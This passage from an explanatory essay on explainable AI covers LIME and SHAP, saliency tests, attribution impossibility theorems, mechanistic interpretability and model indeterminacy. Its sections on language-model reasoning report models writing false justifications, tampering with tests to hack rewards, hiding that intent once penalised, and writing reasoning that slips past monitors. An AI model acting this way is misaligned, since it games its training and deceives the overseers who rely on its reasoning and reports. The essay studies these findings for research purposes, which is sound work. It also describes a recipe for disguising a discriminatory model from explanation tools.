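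These results are good evidence against guided backpropagation as an account of what a network has learned, but weaker evidence for the methods that passed. The scrambling test can expose some bad methods but can't rank the others. In 2023 Binder and colleagues showed that maps with no useful information can easily do well on it. They also found that large signals from the lower layers tend to remain influential after the upper layers become random, so even a faithful map shouldn't change completely.

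### Explanations of a disguised model

LIME and SHAP face a different difficulty, because they learn about a model from its outputs for altered cases, and many altered cases don't resemble anything real. Mixing the features of several defendants can produce a 19-year-old with 30 earlier convictions. Slack and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Their recipe was:

1. Make altered copies of real records and train a program to tell the copies from the real ones.
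2. If a record looks real, decide by race alone.
3. If it looks altered, decide by a feature that has nothing to do with race.

The combined model applies its discriminatory rule to nearly every real person, but the explanation methods mostly receive the outputs of its harmless rule. On the COMPAS records, LIME correctly ranked race as the most important feature when the racist rule was undisguised. When the researchers disguised the rule, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first. The attack also worked on SHAP, though less completely.

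No honest bank would build such a model, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME usually misleads people. The experiment matters most for regulators, who can't assume that the company they're inspecting is honest. They would do better to compare the model's decisions about real applicants of different races, which the disguise doesn't change.

Altered cases can also be useful. In the bank's old records, job length and savings always go together, so tests on those records can't show which of the two a network relies on. LIME could show the loan officer this by trying out applicants who have one without the other. She still wouldn't know which feature predicts repayment.

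### An impossibility theorem

Scrambled weights and disguised models are special cases. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). It concerns methods that give each feature a number, and it holds under these conditions:

- The method is *complete*, so the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as its average output.
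- The method is *linear*, so if one model is the sum of two others, its numbers are the sums of theirs.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough.
- Someone uses only the numbers to answer a question about how the model behaves near a case, for example whether raising a feature would raise the output.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem implies that, in the worst case, the user can do no better than guess. Whatever rule she uses, the class contains models for which her rate of correctly answering "yes" and her rate of correctly answering "no" add up to at most 1, a total she could also get by tossing a coin.

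A model with one feature shows why. Suppose five doses of a drug are equally common, and two models estimate the risk of a side effect as follows:

| Dose (mg) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model P** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Model Q** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both models have an average output of 0.4. For a patient on 2 mg, both output 0.6, so the dose gets a Shapley value of 0.2 in each. But increasing her dose to 3 mg would raise the estimated risk in model P and lower it in model Q. A doctor who saw only the 0.2 could not tell which model it came from. Many people would take a positive value as a reason to lower the dose, but in model Q, lowering the dose would increase the estimated risk.

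The theorem shows that Shapley values don't answer this question, even though 0.2 is exactly what their definition requires. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, the values could still be a decent guide for the models that training usually produces, but someone would have to show this for each kind of model. The theorem doesn't cover plain slopes, because they aren't complete, and they do answer the question for very small changes.

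Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on relevant cases. The doctor could get the right answer by entering 3 mg and looking at the model's output.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary words before they answer. This text isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation, because each new word the model produces, including those in the answer, depends on the words before it. When a problem is hard enough that the model has to write down intermediate results, the text must contain some of what the answer depends on. But it doesn't have to mention everything that influenced the answer, even though it looks like an ideal explanation to a reader.

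In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained specifically to reason. They asked the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing hinted answers that were wrong, the models often wrote false justifications for those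 answers.

An explanation that leaves out one influence on a model's answer may still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. Suppose a model would normally recommend one drug, but recommends another after reading that a professor prefers it, and gives three pharmacological reasons. The professor's preference may have led the model to those reasons, and the model may then have used them to choose the drug. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that such hints can shape the written steps without appearing in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

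So the figures of 25% and 39% probably understate how much of the reasoning is accurate. A doctor would still want to know about the hint, because learning that the recommendation depended on a remark about a professor would undercut her reason for believing it, even if the three pharmacological reasons described the later steps well.

### What happens when developers penalise the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can help developers catch *reward hacking*, in which the model scores well in training without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that its code has to pass. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often wrote openly about such plans, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag them. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing about them, most of the misbehaviour continued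 and the model learned to hide its intent.

Google later found the same effect in one of its own training runs, where a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

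If those features reflect the number of hacks reasonably well, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

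Google's policy is to avoid training models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes this policy with approval, but points out that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor for other reasons too. Argon can often write reasoning that gets past a monitor, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means written reasoning is hardest to fake on the tasks where a model needs it most. Models differ in this ability, and developers may not know how capable a model is of this when they release it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures this didn't exist yet.

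Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes training models to acknowledge the cues that influence them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. These models still learned to exploit the cues when later rewarded for it, but they almost always admitted it, while models without this training usually didn't. The result is promising for cues that developers already know about, but it's less clear that such a model would report an influence nobody thought to include in its training. The model might also mention a cue that made no difference to its answer, so a fair test has to include such cases.

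### Whether explanations help people decide when to rely on a model

Even a faithful explanation may not help people use a model well. Ideally, it would make them more likely to accept the model's answer when it is right and less likely when it is wrong. Studies that report only whether people became more accurate can miss a failure to do this. If the model is right more often than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more, even a meaningless chart, will raise their accuracy.

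In an encouraging early experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which only the wolves, not the huskies, stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten students trusted it. After LIME highlighted the parts of each image that the classifier had used, only three students trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a likely feature rose from 12 to 25. But the students had all studied machine learning, and snow is easy to recognise.

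Clinicians found a similar task much harder. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 of them to diagnose the causes of breathing failure from patient descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the models the clinicians consulted were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps of the regions the model had used, which for the biased models often had little to do with the disease. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

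| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points that the clinicians had lost with the biased models, and even that gain could be due to chance. The heatmaps should have exposed the bias, but a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, and a busy doctor may not stop to ask why those parts mattered.

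Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. In a study by He and colleagues (2025), people could question a system about its advice on loans instead of only reading charts. The conversations improved their understanding and trust, but they still relied on the system too much, and more so when a language model conducted the conversation.

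Seeing more of a model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with the help of a simple linear model. Those who could see all of its workings were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made it easier to see whether the suggested path was open. In easy mazes, such explanations made little difference, since people could check the path anyway. Kim and colleagues' results fit this pattern. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its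 explanation contradicted itself, and in both cases they had something to check besides how convincing the explanation sounded.

An automated monitor can have the same trouble as a human reader. Exame describes a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning, though plausible justifications may have persuaded it. Other researchers have found cases in which reading the reasoning helped. The institute also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

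### Whose opacity the methods reduce

LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps can give some information about which features matter to a model's outputs, usually for one case at a time, but almost none about the steps that produce those outputs. A model's written reasoning does describe steps, but people can't assume that the description is complete. The usefulness of either kind of explanation depends largely on whether people can test it.

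Engineers gain the most from explanations because they can check them. If a saliency map suggests that their pneumonia network relies on annotations in the margin, they can erase the annotations from a thousand images and see whether the scores change. They can use an explanation as a hint, as mathematicians did in finding their theorem about knots, so it doesn't have to be faithful every time. They can also notice when two methods explain the same output differently, whereas a doctor usually sees only one explanation.

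Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that demanding complete faithfulness is a mistake. Scientists understand the world through idealised models that are literally false, and he thinks an approximate model of a network can provide understanding in a similar way. This is plausible, but physicists who ignore friction usually know roughly how much difference it makes. Users of LIME could have similar knowledge if each explanation came with a report of how well the simple model predicts the network's outputs for new cases nearby. Without that report, they can't tell a useful simplification from a false description. Páez also recognises that doctors and parole officers can't be expected to become computer scientists, and he repeats a complaint that researchers often build explanations for themselves instead of for users.

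An explanation helps a doctor little unless it points to something she can examine. A highlighted shadow on the lung is worth a second look, and she can order another scan. A list of Shapley values for 40 blood tests gives her much less to examine, and the experiments suggest that it may make her overconfident. A regulator can learn a good deal if she can run the model on cases she chooses, but very little from explanations the company has selected.

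A rejected loan applicant usually can't run the bank's model. If the bank correctly tells her that it would have lent to her had she earned £3,000 more, she learns one fact about the model. But she has to take the bank's word for it, and she still doesn't know what else would have changed the decision or whether the model treats people like her fairly.

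## Whether there is one correct explanation of a model

Even if the bank gives the rejected applicant a faithful explanation, it might have been able to give her a very different one that was just as faithful. Several different accounts of how a single network works can all pass the usual tests. Two equally accurate models can also reject the same applicant on different grounds, so the explanation she gets depends on which model the bank happened to use.

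### Many circuits in one small network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the internal computations of a neural network in terms people can follow. Researchers usually explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, which is a part of the network that produces that behaviour, and an algorithm that the circuit carries out.

In the pharmacy's nine-number network, the first hidden unit is above zero for anyone who takes at least one of the two drugs, and the second only for those who take both. The network flags a patient when the first unit is above zero and the second isn't, so it computes the logical function XOR.

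Suppose the pharmacy adds two more hidden units, *h*₃ = max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0) and *h*₄ = max(*x*₂ − *x*₁, 0). The unit *h*₃ is above zero only for patients who take A without B, and *h*₄ only for patients who take B without A. The new output is half of the old output plus half of *h*₃ + *h*₄, and the pharmacy flags anyone who scores above 0.25. If an engineer removes either the two new units or the two old ones, patients who take exactly one drug score 0.5 instead of 1, so the network still flags the same people. She now has two explanations, because each pair of units is a circuit that reproduces every decision of the whole network. The old circuit checks for "at least one drug but not both", and the new one checks for "A without B, or B without A".

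In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit.

They first looked for circuits that gave the right answers without the rest of the network. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and required the gate's value to match the unit's activity in every case. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

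They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that behave like its steps. The test for this is an *interchange intervention*, in which researchers copy part of the network's activity from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm says it should. In the original pharmacy network, the hidden values for a patient who takes both drugs are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. For a patient who takes one drug, the second hidden value is 0. If the engineer copies this 0 into the calculation for the first patient, the output becomes 2 and the network flags that patient. This matches the algorithm, because "at least one drug" is still true and "both drugs" is now false. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 algorithms for XOR that a network of that depth could carry out, but tried only two. Both passed every such test, and the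 researchers found 159 perfect ways of matching them to parts of the network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Among networks for which the researchers found at least one explanation, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms, as they went from two to five units per hidden layer. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, so some of the ambiguity probably comes from spare capacity. The researchers also found ambiguity beyond logic gates, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

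It is less clear how many of these explanations really conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The engineer's two explanations of the enlarged pharmacy network are incompatible by this definition, even though the network contains both circuits and adds up their results. Each explanation correctly describes part of the mechanism, and becomes false only if she presents it as the whole. The total of 45,543 probably includes many cases like this.

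### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the pharmacy's network, each step of the algorithm corresponds to one unit. Larger networks often spread the information about one step over many units, so researchers first use a function called an alignment map to re-express a layer's activity in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and then convert back. Researchers usually require the map to be linear, so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' values. But causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, doesn't require linearity. Under this theory, an algorithm correctly describes a network if interventions on the two have matching effects.

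Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network under these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, there is some state that would lead to each possible output.
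- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, this works because the map can do the computing itself. A layer's activity identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do after a swap and produce a state that makes the network do the same. Similarly, someone who may write any codebook can decode a shopping list as a sonnet by putting the sonnet in the codebook.

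Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched the models perfectly even when their weights were still random. Those models couldn't do the task at all, so the map must have supplied the ability.

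Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and their success roughly tracked the model's performance. This is a reason to prefer them, but other researchers have found that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. The dilemma in the title is that a map may be too simple to capture what the network does, or so complicated that it matches something the network doesn't do. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this task but admit they can't justify the preference formally.

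One of their additional experiments suggests another restriction, because the match failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on cases that weren't used to build it. A good score from a simple map on new kinds of sentence is therefore considerably better evidence that a network carries out an algorithm than a perfect score from an unrestricted map, which is very weak evidence.

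### When explanation methods disagree

The same problem arose earlier with methods that score the importance of features, such as LIME and SHAP. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against the denial.

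The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of model. For a network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely when they ranked large patches of a photograph, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two gradient-based methods ranked individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

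Methods can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong. In the second of the two drug models, for example, the 2 mg dose had a positive Shapley value, but the effect of raising the dose slightly was negative. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and the data scientists often didn't know which question they needed answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the answers people either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know.

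*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes instead that developers control the amount of disagreement by training models so that the methods agree about them. This may be convenient, and a model trained this way may be simpler. But developers who train for agreement can't then cite that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### Equal accuracy, opposite explanations

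So far there has been only one model to explain. Suppose now that everyone agrees on the method and it is perfectly faithful. In the bank's old records, half of the customers have both a long-held job and a savings account, and the other half have neither. Two models score applicants as follows, counting 1 for each feature a person has, and the bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.5:

- Model J: 2 × job − savings
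- Model S: 2 × savings − job

Models J and S both give 1 to every old customer with both features and 0 to every one with neither, so their scores for these customers are identical. Both reject a new applicant who has neither feature. In model J, her lack of savings has a Shapley value of +0.5, so it counted in her favour. In model S, it has a value of −1 and was the main reason for her rejection. If she opens a savings account, model S will accept her with a score of 2, while model J will lower her score to −1.

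Many training methods penalise large weights and would avoid this extreme case. But Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, found reversals in models trained on real credit and insurance data. For each of three datasets, they trained the best model 100 times, changing only the random seed. They also collected the top 36 of 1,224 models that differed in design, settings and seed. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people and compared every pair of models within each group. The table gives the chance that two models differ in their five most important features for a person, and the chance that at least one of those features has the opposite sign.

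| Prediction | What varied | Different top five | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed credit card payment | Seed only | 67% | 9% |
| Missed credit card payment | Design, settings and seed | 90% | 55% |
| Serious loan delinquency | Seed only | 47% | 10% |
| Serious loan delinquency | Design, settings and seed | 70% | 29% |
| Car insurance claim | Seed only | 61% | 0.6% |
| Car insurance claim | Design, settings and seed | 89% | 24% |

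The figures for different top fives look worse than they are, since replacing only the fifth feature counts as a difference. The reversals are more troubling, because a bank that changed only the random seed would contradict itself about one of the main features for roughly one borrower in ten. Switching to another good design would cause such contradictions much more often.

The explanations also varied when the models made the same decisions. With a cut-off that accepted half of the applicants, two models disagreed about only 4% to 13% of decisions. For two of the datasets, how much the models' predictions for a person varied was almost unrelated to how much their explanations varied. So even if 50 models all reject an applicant, they may not reject her for the same reasons. Brunet and colleagues showed mathematically that, for linear models, contradictory explanations become more likely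 when features are strongly correlated, as job length and savings are in the bank's records.

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in models of driving. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, they trained models to predict what a car would do in real traffic, such as steering left or stopping, and to identify the object that caused the action. They kept 100 models built from decision trees and 32 neural networks, all performing within 5% of the best of their kind. For each scene, they measured how closely the models agreed on the importance of about 40 features, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks. It rose to 0.40 and 0.14 where the models had identified the right object.

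The tree models agreed much more about which few features mattered most than about the full ranking, and most people would read only the top of the list. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity comes from the problem itself as well as from the models. That may be partly true, since a driver might stop for the person on the crossing or for the ball rolling into the road. The choice of model must matter too, because the trees agreed much more than the networks did. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models relied on different good reasons or whether some had learned shortcuts.

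Apicella and colleagues also compared explanations within their pools of 100 networks, each of which varied only one source of randomness. They compared only pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input. On tables of numbers, networks that differed in their initial weights generally shared fewer important features than networks that differed in any other source of randomness. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. Including slightly less accurate networks hardly changed the agreement on images, so a stricter accuracy standard would not have made those explanations more consistent. The researchers caution that two networks with different importance scores may still compute their answers in the same way.

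### Narrowing the choice

One reply is that several explanations can be true at once. The first hidden unit of the pharmacy's network checks whether a patient takes at least one drug. It also counts the drugs, since its value is 0, 1 or 2. The second description is more detailed, but the two are compatible. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations at different levels can coexist, so they compared only explanations of the same kind. They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply doesn't help the applicant, because her lack of savings can't have both helped and harmed her in the same model, by the same measure.

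Another reply is that the tests were too easy. A circuit passed Méloux and colleagues' test if it was enough to produce the behaviour, whether or not the network needed it. The engineer with the enlarged pharmacy network could also test what happens when she removes a circuit. Since she can remove either one without changing a decision, neither is necessary, and the claim that either is the whole mechanism is false. This leaves the description that includes both. She would not have reached it by choosing the smallest circuit, because both have two hidden units. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that anyone should reject an explanation because it involves one more unit than its rival.

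Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out such criteria more generally. They distinguish three claims that a researcher might make about a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** activity in a certain layer predicts whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** changing that activity changes how often the model refuses.
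- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt with which a user tricked the model into complying, changing the activity would have made it refuse.

Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. Activity could predict refusal without causing it, if something in an earlier layer causes both. If disabling a circuit makes refusals rarer on the prompts researchers tried, the circuit matters for those prompts, but it may not be the only mechanism and may not work against new tricks. Joshi and colleagues think researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports.

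They ask researchers to state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish and what further evidence would, but they don't promise that a single explanation will remain. For example, if the tone and topic of a set of texts always change together, no method can determine from those texts alone which of the two a feature inside the model represents. The researcher needs texts in which one changes without the other, just as the bank needs applicants with savings and a new job. This seems the right standard, and it is easier to meet for models than for borrowers because a researcher can write new texts in an afternoon.

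A more relaxed reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues objected that interchange interventions on language models can activate normally inactive pathways, and so produce an explanation that misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the explanation still lets people predict and control what the model does. This is a good defence if the aim is control, but a weaker one if the aim is to know whether the model will be safe when nobody is intervening.

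Differences between explanations can even be useful. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, combine accurate models whose explanations differ and treat agreement among them as a sign of a reliable prediction. If one model relies on job length, another relies on savings, and both recommend a loan, the recommendation doesn't depend on which of the two features matters. If the models disagree, the applicant is probably unlike the people in the records. The combined models beat standard methods when there were many good models to choose from, in some cases by more than 0.20 in AUROC.

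*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that combining models can also make explanations more consistent. The average of models J and S gives job and savings a weight of 0.5 each, so the applicant's lack of savings counts slightly against her. This explanation is faithful if the bank bases its decisions on the averaged model. But if the bank uses model J and only averages the explanations, it tells her something false about the model that rejected her.

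### An explanation as a reason for trust

Suppose a hospital tells a doctor that she can trust its pneumonia network because researchers have found the circuit it uses, and the circuit responds to shadows on the lung. Now suppose the same tests support another circuit equally well. She still has this reason to trust the network if the other circuit combines the same information about the lung in a different order, but not if it responds to annotations in the margin. She can do without a unique explanation, but only if all the explanations that survive testing agree on the point that matters for her patients.

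How the hospital chose the explanation also matters. Suppose a network does rely on annotations, and each of six explanation methods has a 20% chance of leaving them off its list of important features. If the methods' errors are independent, there is about a 74% chance that at least one list omits the annotations. Real methods' errors are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a hospital that tried all six and showed the doctor only the most reassuring result has given her much weaker evidence than one that chose its method in advance.

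Even correct advice may not help the rejected applicant if equally accurate models give conflicting explanations. The bank may tell her, correctly for model S, that opening a savings account would get her the loan, and then switch to model J before she applies again. Brunet and colleagues point out that without some guarantee of how long a model will stay in use, such explanations may be of little use to the people who receive them, or even harm them. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a year. It could also report how often a feature ranks among the most important across many good models, as Apicella and colleagues suggest. If savings ranked among them in only 20 of 50 models, she would at least know that the advice depended heavily on which model the bank had picked.

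## What a correct explanation of a model justifies believing about the world

Suppose a scientist has a model that passes every test of its predictions, and a perfectly faithful explanation of how the model works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that she still doesn't know how the phenomenon itself works.

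### Why accuracy and faithfulness aren't enough

Their argument is short:

1. To find out whether a model is reliable, people compare its outputs with what actually happens.
2. To find out whether an explanation is faithful, they compare it with the model.
3. Neither comparison checks whether the model reaches its outputs in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.
4. So a reliable model and a faithful explanation don't by themselves justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

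They use "how a phenomenon works" to mean its causes and mechanisms, including what would happen if someone interfered with it. They object when a scientist learns that a network relies on some feature of a brain scan and concludes that this feature causes the disease. They do not dispute reliabilists' views about predictions.

The argument for premise 3 uses three cases. In the easiest, networks read chest X-rays partly by markers on the images and failed at new hospitals. Ordinary testing can expose that kind of mistake, but not the mistakes in the other two cases.

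### A misleading feature that never fails

Suppose that in every hospital where anyone can test two networks, staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones. One network relies on the lungs and the other on posture. They give the same output for every available patient, so no check based on their test records can tell them apart.

Adding records from more hospitals doesn't help. If disease and posture don't always occur together at a new hospital, the posture network will start making mistakes, but then posture was only an ordinary shortcut. If they still occur together, the new records are as uninformative as the old ones.

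A single patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person could settle the matter. By assumption, no such patient will turn up, so researchers have to create the case by editing an image to add signs of disease without changing the posture, or look for a ward that positions everybody the same way. Oh and Jin point out that both methods require prior knowledge about patients. The researchers need to know which changes to an image amount to disease, or where disease and posture are not linked.

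This is like the bank's problem with job length and savings, except that the bank only had to wait for new customers. A faithful explanation is still valuable because it can show that a network relies on posture, which the test records can't, and any radiologist knows that posture isn't a lung disease. An explanation helps less when nobody knows what to expect. If a network predicted schizophrenia from an unfamiliar pattern in brain scans, researchers would still have to find out whether the pattern was part of the illness or had another cause, such as medication.

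### Perfect prediction by a different mechanism

In the remaining case, the model uses no misleading features and is right about every possible input, but it works differently from the phenomenon. Suppose patients in the pharmacy example get a rash if they take exactly one of drugs A and B. One circuit, an adding network, counts a patient's drugs and cancels the result if there are two. The other, a matching network, detects A without B, or B without A. Both are right for all four combinations of the drugs.

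At least two things could be happening in the patients' bodies:

- Clearance: both drugs release the same irritant, and patients who take both release so much that an enzyme starts to clear it.
- Blocking: each drug causes a rash in its own way, and each blocks the other's effect.

The adding network resembles clearance, and the matching network resembles blocking. A scientist who has the adding network and a perfectly faithful explanation of it might infer that there is an enzyme. If the real mechanism is blocking, she is wrong, even though her model is perfectly accurate.

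The mistake could matter to a patient who takes a double dose of A alone. If clearance is the mechanism, the enzyme would remove the irritant and she would have no rash, but if blocking is the mechanism, she would presumably have one. Neither network's perfect record covers this case, because the inputs record whether a patient takes a drug but not the dose. So a model can be right about every input it was built for, and people who rely on it can still wrongly predict what will happen when they change something else.

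Oh and Jin conclude that a scientist isn't justified in believing the explanation even if her network happens to match the real mechanism. Another scientist could have an equally accurate model and an equally faithful explanation and still be wrong, so Oh and Jin think that accuracy and faithfulness can't justify either scientist's belief.

Evidence can justify a belief without guaranteeing it. Suppose two people read the time from normally reliable clocks, one of which has stopped. The person with the working clock is still justified in believing what it shows, even though the other person has the same kind of evidence. Similarly, if accurate models nearly always shared the mechanism of what they model, accuracy would be good evidence about mechanisms. An argument against inferring mechanisms from accuracy therefore has to show that accurate models often work differently from what they model,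 not just that they can. Oh and Jin say that this is the ordinary case in machine learning.

### How often accurate models find the mechanism

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), thinks the networks scientists now train usually predict only a narrow range of phenomena, and may succeed just by picking up correlations. He grants that a network that predicted an extremely broad range might have to track real laws or causes.

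Experiments on planetary motion support his caution. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the paths of planets very accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet at each moment. A network that already relied on Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but the forces it output were badly wrong. The formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

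Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found part of the reason. The earlier network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, and had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training to make it more robust to its own small errors. This network predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to the whole path so far, much as Kepler did. When they restricted its input to the most recent positions, it computed something close to Newton's gravitational forces.

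Two networks of the same general kind can both predict orbits, one using geometry and the other using forces. An astronomer who didn't know Newton's work could learn from a faithful account of the Kepler-like network that orbits are ellipses, but not why they are. Two experiments on simulated planets can't show how often accurate networks miss the mechanism elsewhere, but they do show that accuracy alone doesn't justify assuming a network has found it.

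### Building causes into the model

Researchers could try to avoid the problem by allowing only models whose parts match the real causes. A faithful explanation of such a model would describe the phenomenon too. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object that interpretability research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". They make the related proposal that developers design networks to learn reusable mechanisms during training.

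Oh and Jin raise two objections to building causes into a model. First, the restriction is itself a claim about the phenomenon, so the researchers have assumed the structure rather than discovered it. Second, a restriction specifies the structure only to a certain level of detail. A pharmacologist might require her network to calculate the amount of irritant, then the activity of the enzyme, then the risk of a rash. An explanation could correctly report those steps, but the network might get from irritant to enzyme in a way that is nothing like the chemistry. To rule that out, she would have to specify every detail herself, which would leave nothing for the network to learn.

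Beisbart calls the first worry "explanation in, explanation out". His example is a network that Lemos and colleagues trained in 2023 on the orbits of real planets and used to recover Newton's law of gravitation. They had designed the network so that its links represented forces between bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

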